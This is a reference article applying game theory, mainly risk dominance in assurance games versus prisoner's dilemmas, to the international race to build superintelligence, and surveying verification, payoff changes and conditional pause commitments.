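# Making AI safety cooperation risk-dominant through verification, commitments and payoff changes

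## Risk dominance and the AI race

A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, are competing to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from stopping first, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

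Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has long shown that parties who would all gain from cooperating may still refuse because each doubts the others. Some AI policy proposals try to address this problem by letting rivals check on one another, tying each party's promises to the others' conduct, or changing what each side gains or loses. In game-theoretic terms, they aim to make cooperation *risk-dominant*.

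### Two games that look alike

Two parties, which may be states or companies, each choose to hold back (cooperate) or race (defect). One party's payoff is R if both cooperate, T if it alone defects, S if it alone cooperates and P if both defect. With more than two parties, each has to trust all the others, which is harder.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so two sensible parties both defect and get P, although both would prefer R. An assurance game, also called a stag hunt, differs only in that R is greater than T; P is still greater than S. (The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone.) Each side now does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can do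 better by changing only its own choice.

Everyday descriptions of the AI race rarely separate the two games. Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", reasoning that any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. That risk makes S worse than P, which is true in both games. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a party that felt sure its rival had stopped would still want to race.

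### The belief threshold

In an assurance game, expectations decide which equilibrium the parties reach. Let p be the probability that the other side cooperates. Cooperating then yields pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting yields pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is better when p(R − T) exceeds (1 − p)(P − S), and solving for p gives the lowest probability at which it is worth the risk:

p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

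P − S is what a player loses by holding back when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back. If the first loss is larger, p* is above one half.

Suppose R = 10, T = 9, S = 0 and P = 5. Mutual cooperation gives each party twice the payoff of mutual defection, and neither gains by defecting alone. Yet p* is 5/6, or 83%, so a party that thinks its rival is 80% likely to cooperate should still defect. Both parties can therefore end up defecting even though mutual cooperation is stable and they both prefer it.

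In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways an equilibrium can be attractive. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, which is the range of beliefs from which players move towards it. The basin for cooperation runs from p* to 1, so its size is 1 − p*, and in a symmetric two-player game cooperation is risk-dominant when p* is below one half. In the example, cooperation is payoff-dominant but not risk-dominant, because its basin is only 17%.

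Harsanyi and Selten at first held that rational players of a stag hunt would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but in 1995 Harsanyi favoured risk dominance instead. Two 1993 papers, one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and the other by Peyton Young, studied populations whose members usually choose the best reply to what others are doing but occasionally make a mistake. As mistakes become rarer, such a population becomes almost certain to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when everyone would be better off at the other. Players who copy successful neighbours can reach the better equilibrium. These results concern many encounters over a long time, so they apply only loosely to a race to build a decisive technology, which may happen only once. What follows relies mainly on the calculation of p*, which does not require repeated encounters.

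### A model of the race

The philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen supplied a compact model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay of August 2026 on the discussion forum LessWrong. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. If one builds, it wins. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first superintelligence settles the matter, because it can stop or defeat any later one. With probability q the winner's AI is misaligned, which here means that the winner loses control of it, and both sides then suffer doom. Write W for the payoff of winning with an AI that stays under control, L for losing to such an AI and D for doom:

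- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W + qD
- S = (1 − q)L + qD
- P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD

The difference P − S is (1 − q)(W − L)/2, which is positive for any q below 1, so racing is always the better reply to a rival that races. The type of game then depends on whether a solo win is worth more than a mutual pause, that is, whether T is above 0. T falls below 0 once q exceeds W/(W + |D|), which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

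Papenhausen wrote this in response to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that deterrence cannot work for advanced AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1%.

The table applies the formulas with W = 1 and D = −9. Its figures and all the values of p* given below for published models are this reference's own calculations.

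| q | L | T | S | P | p* | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 | none | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −1 | −0.50 | −2.20 | −1.35 | 63% | Assurance game, racing risk-dominant |
| 20% | −1 | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 | 44% | Assurance game, pause risk-dominant |
| 20% | −3 | −1.00 | −4.20 | −2.60 | 62% | Assurance game, racing risk-dominant |

In the second row, a mutual pause is an equilibrium, and both sides greatly prefer it to a mutual race (0 against −1.35). But a party that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race expects −1.10 from pausing and about −0.93 from racing, so it races. With L = −1, the pause becomes risk-dominant only when q passes 18.2%. When losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, the odds of misalignment must be twice as high for the pause to be risk-dominant as for it to be an equilibrium. When q is between 10% and 18.2%, an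 agreement is possible in Papenhausen's sense, but it is still the riskier choice.

### The fear of losing

The crossover formula does not contain L, the payoff of losing the race. As Papenhausen points out, this means that fear of losing, however bad the loss would be, never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This answers Ash's argument as Ash put it, but the fear can still do harm. L counts in full in S, the payoff of pausing alone, but only by half in P, the payoff when both parties race, because each then has an even chance of winning. A worse L therefore widens the gap P − S and raises p*.

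The last two rows of the table assume the same danger of misalignment, but in the last row each side regards defeat as three times as bad as victory is good. This change alone raises the threshold p* from 44% to 62%, and the pause is no longer risk-dominant unless q reaches 25%. Two governments could agree entirely about the technical danger and both prefer a mutual pause, yet still race because each thinks life under the other's AI would be intolerable. Papenhausen says the hard part of a stag hunt is "verification and assurance". The size of p* measures how hard that part is, and it depends on political enmity as well as engineering.

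### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Several authors model the race as a prisoner's dilemma, or begin there, and disagree mostly about the inputs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the policy institute RAND, has two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. In the model, one of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can stand in for human thought on most economic and military tasks. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the harm from a catastrophe weighted by its likelihood.

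Accelerating alone brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than the shared cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the structure of an assurance game. Despite its title, their study covers both cases and leaves open which one describes the real world. In the second case, p* equals the expected gain divided by c, so restraint is risk-dominant only when c is more than twice the gain.

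A second RAND paper reaches a similar conclusion in more steps. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the contest between the United States and China as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation brings the most growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the situation worse. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma until Root adds cumulative existential risks, such as misuse and misalignment, which create conditions for cooperation.

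The same holds for *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models that classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates over autonomous strike drones. The minister's state gains a decisive edge if it accelerates while its rival holds back, and the scenario mentions a constant risk of misfires only if both accelerate. This is a fair description of many weapons, but it omits the danger a state would face even if it won the race alone with a technology that might escape its control.

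Relative power also affects whether a country prefers to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is the best-known argument for an American race, thought any arms control agreement in a tight race would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding. He also saw the danger of misalignment as a reason to race, since a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. In Papenhausen's model, if such a leader would win 80% of the time when both sides race, a mutual race at q = 5% is worth 0.12 to the leader and a mutual pause is worth 0, so the leader prefers the race and no longer faces a dilemma of any kind.

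At q = 20%, however, the leader needs 56% confidence that the other side will pause before it pauses itself, and the laggard only 24%, because the leader loses more if it pauses while the other races. For unequal players, Harsanyi and Selten's criterion makes the pause risk-dominant when the two thresholds add up to less than 100%. These add up to 80%, against 89% for two equals, so a lead makes pausing slightly easier overall but harder for the leader. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that near-equality favours racing. They assign a 15% risk of catastrophe to racing and none to pausing, then vary the capability gap, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. When that harm is small, both states race, especially if they are nearly equal. When it is very large, both pause whatever the other does. Between these extremes they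 find an assurance game, which they call Trust, and a region they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard gambles on overtaking it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. He also took for granted that Washington would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead. If either assumption fails, the 0.12 is lost.

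### Arguments for the assurance game

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the premises used to justify it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, then a race risks war between great powers and loss of control, and it also threatens liberal democracy at home. They argue that states therefore face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Katja Grace had long argued more broadly that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor, a point Grace (2026) returns to in *AI as a Trojan horse race*.

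*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by changing one payoff at a time. It starts with the racers' own payoffs, R = 3, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 2. The many risks of a hurried race lower P to 1. Doubts about whether the winner would dominate lower T to 3, since rivals may steal the leading model, sabotage its data centres or trail only slightly behind. The benefits of active cooperation then raise R to 5. R exceeds T only after this last step, so the paper's conclusion depends on cooperation being worth a good deal more than the mere absence of a race.

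Taken literally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers give a p* of one third, which would make cooperation risk-dominant. They warn, however, that only the order of the payoffs in their tables matters. The order is enough to identify a stag hunt but not to settle risk dominance. If R were 3.2 instead of 5, the order would be the same but p* would be 83%. Much of the dispute over which game describes the AI race has this limit, since a critic can win it and still be far from showing that restraint is a sensible bet.

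A dynamic model suggests that the AI race is an assurance game only at intermediate levels of risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two profit-seeking firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. At low levels of risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. In Papenhausen's model this last region is the single point q = 1, because only the winner's AI can do harm and a party that joins a race adds nothing to the danger. Papenhausen notes that if a loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing could be the better choice over a range of q, whatever the rival did.

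### Whose q?

The parties' behaviour depends on what they believe q to be, not on its true value, which nobody knows. Roussel and colleagues make the same point about the cost of losing control, and argue from expert statements, government actions and opinion polls that the perceived cost is rising. Papenhausen reports what the heads of AI companies have said about the risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of catastrophe of 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has called the risk "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible".

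The case for pausing depends as much on how bad a decision-maker thinks doom is, compared with how good winning is, as on how likely they think doom is. If they put the probability of doom at 10% and D = −9, they are exactly at the crossover, where p* is 100% and a pause is justified only if they are certain the rival will pause too. With the same 10% and D = −99, p* is 9%.

Both sides' beliefs also have to match. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks and rewards, and list this among the model's limitations. Suppose one side puts q at 20% and the other at 5%. The second side is playing a prisoner's dilemma and will race. If the first side knows this, it will race too, although it would otherwise have gladly kept a pause.

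Confidence in one's own caution has the same effect. Suppose a government puts the risk at 8% if its own laboratories win and at 30% if the rival's do. It then values a solo win at 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20, which is better than a pause, and racing is also its better response if the rival races. By its own estimates, the government is in a prisoner's dilemma, however alarming it finds the technology in other hands. If both governments think this way, both will race because each believes it would be the more careful winner.

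Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when a country races, it persuades its rival that mutual restraint is hopeless, so expecting a race can cause one. In the terms above, every visible acceleration lowers the rival's p, and once p falls below p*, the rival's best reply is to accelerate too. Evidence about the danger can change q. Inspecting a rival's data centres can change p, and can also change p* if it gives warning in time.

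## How verification and changed payoffs make cooperation less risky

States that want peace still alarm one another when they arm for protection. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that they are more likely to cooperate if both sides gain more from cooperation, if a side that cooperates alone loses less, if a side gains less by cheating, if both lose more when cooperation breaks down, or if each side comes to expect the other to cooperate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies these five factors to AI companies under new names. It is about firms deciding how much to spend on safety, but its rule for when to cooperate is the calculation behind p*. The examples below come from a companion article, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

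| Quantity | Helpful change | Name in Askell and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Higher | High Trust | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| R | Higher | Shared Upside | Fraud specialists from different firms exchange methods |
| S | Higher | Low Exposure | Electronics makers that ignore EU limits on lead solder cannot sell there, so they take no EU sales from those that comply |
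| T | Lower | Low Advantage | A USB plug that departs from the standard fits few devices |
| P | Lower | Shared Downside | After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry founded its own inspectorate |

The payoffs affect p* only through the two gaps P − S and R − T, so raising R does the same work as lowering T by an equal amount, and raising S the same as lowering P. In Papenhausen's model with q = 15%, improving any one of the four by 0.3 brings p* down from 63% to about 52%. (The figures for detection, false alarms, transfers and fines in what follows are this reference's own calculations.)

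Jervis noticed that lowering P can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into the game of Chicken. This happens if a mutual race becomes worse than pausing alone, while a lone racer still does better than it would under a mutual pause. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will race regardless, so that the other backs down.

### Why detection counts twice

Suppose both sides have agreed to pause and each watches the other. Let d be the probability of timely detection, meaning that one side discovers the other's secret racing early enough to respond before it falls behind. If it does, the two are back in an ordinary race and each gets P. The payoffs of cheating and of being cheated become:

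- T' = (1 − d)T + dP
- S' = (1 − d)S + dP

P lies between S and T, so detection lowers a cheat's expected payoff and raises its victim's. In this model P is exactly halfway between them, so detection multiplies p* by 1 − d. The table keeps W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9 from the base example.

| q | d | T' | S' | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | −0.50 | −2.20 | 63% |
| 15% | 21% | −0.68 | −2.02 | 50% |
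| 15% | 50% | −0.93 | −1.78 | 31% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.50 | −1.40 | none |
| 5% | 53% | 0.00 | −0.90 | 99% |
| 5% | 77% | −0.23 | −0.67 | 49% |

At q = 15%, pausing becomes risk-dominant once d, the chance of catching a cheat in time, reaches about 21%, which is a modest requirement for an inspectorate. At q = 5%, the parties start in a prisoner's dilemma, and d must exceed 53% for a mutual pause to be an equilibrium and 76% for it to be risk-dominant. Papenhausen remarks in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that a treaty strictly needs no enforcement once both sides of a stag hunt are sure of each other. That holds at q = 15%, where inspection only has to reassure each side that the other will pause. At q = 5%, each side would cheat if it expected to get away with it, so inspection has to deter cheating.

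The two effects can also occur separately. With q = 15% and d = 50%, the victim's insurance alone would bring p* to 46%, and the deterrent alone would bring it to 48%. If only one state can monitor the other, the monitoring state has the insurance and the monitored state faces the deterrent, so their thresholds are 46% and 48%. These add up to less than 100%, so the pause is still risk-dominant.

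### Sources of detection

Most proposals begin with compute governance, the use of chips and data centres to observe or limit AI development. Frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines for them, and that three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production.

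A chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. Hardware-enabled guarantees would address this by attaching a secure processor to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to record or restrict the chip's work. Rivals would have to trust the device, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how they might come to trust it. The parties could design it together, or each could build an overlapping component so that neither relies on the other's. Inspectors would then take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, a state that slipped in 1,000 doctored devices would have a 63% chance of being caught at that stage. If the state needed only 200, that chance would fall to about 20%.

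Verification can also rely on information from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical (security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters) and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues regard the layers as largely independent. If they were independent, six layers with a 25% chance each of catching a cheat would together catch one 82% of the time, enough to make a pause risk-dominant even at q = 5%. But a state that hides a data centre from satellites will probably also choose its staff for loyalty, so the layers are likely to fail together.

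Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made them the first part of a three-step plan and called them the key step for making commitments to slow down verifiable. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei cites the precedent of banking supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Another precedent is the US nuclear regulator, which has kept resident inspectors at every plant since 1978. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had begun working with them by November. Such evaluators can make it much harder to misjudge what a declared company is doing, but they cannot observe undeclared projects.

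### What is feasible now

Low-tech verification methods could be used soonest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could enter data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need little preparation. Other methods would take longer, and estimates of how long differ. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build and deploy monitoring devices outside the chips within months, but that new mechanisms inside the chips would take years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one kind of retrofitted guarantee would take less than two years to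 design and test.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that states could get around all the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather raw evidence of a cluster's activity without a processor that both sides must trust. Still, if the race is decided within three years, verification early in the race will have to rely on visits, cameras, informants and spies.

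### What stays hidden

Arms inspectors have often had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could tell a banned Soviet SS-20 from an outwardly identical SS-25 by its neutron signature, an example given in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). No comparable instrument can detect from outside whether an AI system is dangerous, but data centres give off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip), because a site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since the cooling at a tenth of that size looks like a hospital's and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

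These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave around a million unaccounted for. Their limit of 10,000 comes from a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may do better.

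Better algorithms are even harder to police, and they also make chips harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half were developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, too few for any known method to detect reliably. Each such advance lets a smaller, less visible cluster do what once required a large one, so d will tend to fall during a long pause unless detection methods improve.

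Inspectors have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. Scher also estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for interviews and intelligence work. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative, and the guess applies only while people still do most of the research. Investigators cannot interview a copied AI system's colleagues, although they could monitor the system itself with fewer legal and moral objections.

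### Late detection

The calculation depends on detection being timely. Suppose inspectors visit once a year and never miss a violation, but a secret project needs only three months to gain a decisive lead. If the project starts at a random time, d is 25%, which is barely enough to make the pause risk-dominant at q = 15%. If it needs only two months, d falls to 17%, which is too low. A cheat that knows the schedule will start the day after a visit, when d is zero. This is the best argument for using continuous cameras and resident evaluators instead of periodic inspections.

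Americans disagreed about the same thing when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. If superintelligence gives its first owner control of everything within weeks, no state can safely wait, and detecting the cheating afterwards is useless.

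The victim must also be able to respond once it detects a violation. The formulas assume that it can return to an even race after a warning, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify how it should respond. A pause that leaves chips and research teams ready to restart lets the victim respond quickly, but it also lets the cheat start quickly, while dismantling them slows both. Jervis advised splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side can gain much from a single betrayal. For AI, this would favour limits on each successive increase in capability over one agreement that stakes everything at once, provided that no single increase is decisive.

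### False alarms

Verification can also raise false alarms. Ansari reports classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy where the data centre cooperates, but found no published false-positive rate for methods based on power consumption. Even a small rate would matter, because if inspectors monitored 10,000 sites and wrongly suspected 1% of them, they would have to investigate 100 innocent operators.

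Let f be the probability that a false alarm destroys a genuine pause and restarts the race. The payoff of mutual cooperation then falls to R' = (1 − f)R + fP. At q = 15% and d = 50%, an f of 10% raises p* only from 31% to 35%, and the pause stays risk-dominant until f passes 37%. At q = 5%, the pause stops being risk-dominant once f passes 16%, even with d at 80%. Making the alarms more sensitive raises both d and f, so the most sensitive alarms are not necessarily the best. Askell and colleagues recommend a degree of forgiveness because an error can otherwise start a cycle of distrust that neither side wanted.

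In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, a move Amodei applauded. A hotline is a confidence-building measure, which gives each side information but does not prove that the other is keeping an agreement. A government could use it to explain an accident before its rival mistook the accident for cheating, which would lower f. It might also raise p a little. But it would not change d, because a state racing in secret would not have to report it. Reassuring statements have the same weakness. Jervis advised states to understate what they would gain by exploiting others, but a government that meant to cheat would say much the same thing.

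Verification has drawbacks of its own, which lower R too. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

### When information feeds the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can each give up safety for speed, and finds that the danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A leader takes more risks when it knows a competitor is close behind. An inspector could therefore do harm by reporting that the other side is only weeks behind.

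That model's result bears on what inspectors should disclose, but it is not evidence against inspection itself, because the teams in the model have no agreement to verify. Knowing that a rival has kept its promise raises p, whereas knowing the rival's exact position may make racing more attractive. Harack and colleagues describe a way to verify compliance without revealing that position. A data centre would issue cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix what data it used without disclosing the data. A neutral facility, built and guarded by both sides, would later check the real data against the rules and release only the verdict. Simpler methods reveal more. Anyone who counts a rival's chips learns how strong the rival is, and embedded evaluators learn much more, so it matters whom they report to.

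### Penalties, markets and shared winnings

Governments can also change the payoffs directly. Askell and colleagues treat regulation, liability and consumer demand as ways of doing this. Fines and damages make cutting corners less profitable, and customers may pay more for a safe product. In the base example at q = 15%, a penalty of 0.175 on anyone who races makes pausing risk-dominant. If the penalty falls only on a party that races alone, it must be twice as large, because it lowers T but not P.

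Penalties work better on companies than on states, because no authority above states can collect them. They also depend on detecting violations. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a court cannot make a firm pay for a catastrophe that exceeds the firm's means or destroys the court. Restricting market access does not require a court. If a country admits only AI systems that meet a safety standard, a company that ignores the standard loses sales there and takes none from companies that comply. This lowers T and raises S, but only for parties racing for revenue, and would have little effect on a government racing for military supremacy.

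The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even at a high risk of catastrophe because everyone shares the risk while the winner keeps the prize. Sharing the prize reduces this incentive. Suppose the parties agree that whoever wins with an AI still under control will transfer 0.5 to the loser. W falls from 1 to 0.5 and L rises from −1 to −0.5. At q = 15%, T becomes −0.93 and S −1.78, exactly as with 50% detection, and p* again falls to 31%, but this time without inspectors having to find anything. At q = 5%, as with detection, 0.5 is not quite enough, and the transfer must exceed 0.53.

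Jervis described a similar case in Rhodesia, where a proposal would have guaranteed white residents fair payment for their property if they left. The guarantee would have made it safer to stay, because nobody would have needed to be among the first to leave to avoid a ruinous loss.

Payments can also win over a party that would rather race. In the example where the leader would win 80% of mutual races, a race at q = 5% is worth 0.12 to the leader and −1.02 to the laggard. If the laggard paid the leader anything between 0.12 and 1.02 for a pause, both would be better off than in the race. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that when cooperation creates more total value but leaves one side worse off, redistribution can make it worthwhile for both.

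A country or company that controlled the only superintelligence could keep everything instead of making the transfer it had promised, and a rival that expects this will disregard the promise. Inspection can reveal that the promise was broken, but by then nobody may be able to enforce it. The parties would have to bind themselves while the outcome was still uncertain, for instance by holding shares in one another's projects.

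## Conditional commitments and company pledges

Committing to restraint is dangerous if nobody else does the same. A *conditional commitment*, a promise to show restraint if specified others verifiably do so too, removes most of the danger.

Suppose one side offers to pause on a set date if the other agrees and admits inspectors. If the other refuses, both keep racing and get P, as they would have without the offer. If it agrees and keeps its word, both get R. With perfect inspection, the offering side cannot end up worse off by making the offer, so p*, the confidence it needs, falls to zero. This holds even at q = 5% in the base example, where the parties start in a prisoner's dilemma, because both still prefer a mutual pause (0) to a mutual race (−0.45).

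Real inspectors miss some violations, so a rival might agree and then race in secret. At q = 15% and a 50% chance of timely detection, the side that keeps its promise still needs 31% confidence that its rival will do the same. However, it now has to judge whether a rival that has accepted inspection is lying, whereas before the offer it had to guess whether a rival that had promised nothing would stop voluntarily.

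A conditional promise can also fail without anybody breaking it. If two companies each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep racing while each waits for the other. They need a common signal to start pausing.

In a larger group, a *threshold pledge* binds nobody until a set number of parties have joined. If five companies consider a pledge to halt that takes effect at the fourth signature, the first three risk nothing by signing, and the fourth knows that its signature will make the other three halt too. The threshold can also depend on the parties' size. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 parties responsible for at least 55% of emissions had joined, and an AI pledge could similarly require signatories to hold a minimum share of computing power. A low threshold leaves signatories exposed to whoever stays out, but a high one lets any holdout block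 the agreement, as has happened with the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which needs ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force.

### The terms of a pause

A usable commitment must specify what starts the pause, who must stop, how they prove they have stopped, what ends the pause and who decides disputed cases. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one design in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their proposal, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and one failed test can stop work at several companies. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead calls it the most developed proposal of its kind in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

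| Term | Alaga and Schuett's answer |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities |
| Members | Its developer, and other developers working on similar models |
| Proof of compliance | Weak if companies act voluntarily; stronger if they share an auditor |
| End condition | Developers have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds |
| Adjudicator | Each company, the shared auditor or a regulator, depending on the version |

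Under this scheme, a company that finds a danger in its own model does not fall behind by admitting it, because its competitors stop similar work too. But a company that is behind would welcome the leader failing a test, and the leader has a reason to test less rigorously.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Alek Westover, 2026) criticises a related design, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it cannot. Westover compares this to braking only near the edge of a cliff. Thieves may also steal a company's discoveries before it has deployed or even built anything dangerous. And since nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a highly capable model is safe, the auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. A rival that distrusts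 the auditors will also distrust the pause. It could more easily check a cruder trigger, such as a cap on computing power, although a cap is a less precise guide to danger.

### When a promise carries no information

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a more basic objection in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). If a player gains from the other's cooperation whether or not it plans to cooperate itself, the other learns nothing from its promise to cooperate. In Aumann's example, R = 9, T = 8, S = 0 and P = 7, so p* is 88%. A player that intends to defect gets 8 if the other cooperates and 7 if not, so it will promise to cooperate as readily as an honest player.

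The objection applies whenever T is greater than P. In the base example at q = 15%, T is −0.50 and P is −1.35, so a party that intends to race gains 0.85 by persuading its rival to pause. T exceeds P in this model at every q below 1, because a party that is going to race would rather race alone.

Experiments suggest that people are more honest, or more trusting, than Aumann's argument implies. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness had one player in a game of this type tell the other which move to expect. When the sender wrote the message before choosing a move, most pairs cooperated. When the sender had to choose first and write afterwards, the message helped much less. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), Clark, Kay and Sefton let both players send messages and compared two games. In the first, a defector earned the same whatever the other player did. In the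 second, a defector earned more if the other player cooperated. Messages were less effective in the second game, as Aumann had predicted.

Talk can help, but it helps least in games with the payoffs of the AI race. The volunteers also played for small sums. Charness's reversed order may be closer to a company's position, since the company has usually bought its chips and planned its next training runs by the time an executive promises restraint.

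A promise is informative when a liar would lose more by making it than it would gain from the lie. Suppose a party puts q at 15% and would keep a pause, but its rival suspects that it puts q at 5% and would race. The honest party gains 1.35 if a mutual pause replaces a mutual race. A secret racer gains 0.95 if its rival pauses. A sacrifice, such as giving up part of a lead, would therefore distinguish the honest party from a secret racer if it were worth more than 0.95 and less than 1.35. That is a very large sacrifice, since winning the race is worth only 1.

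Inspection lets a company prove its honesty with a much smaller sacrifice. A 50% chance of timely detection halves the secret racer's expected gain, so a sacrifice of about 0.48 is enough. With an 80% chance, 0.19 is enough. A company could also post a deposit that it would forfeit if caught racing. The deposit would have to exceed 0.95 at 50% detection but only 0.24 at 80%. An honest company would get it back unless inspectors raised a false alarm.

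### The pledges of 2026

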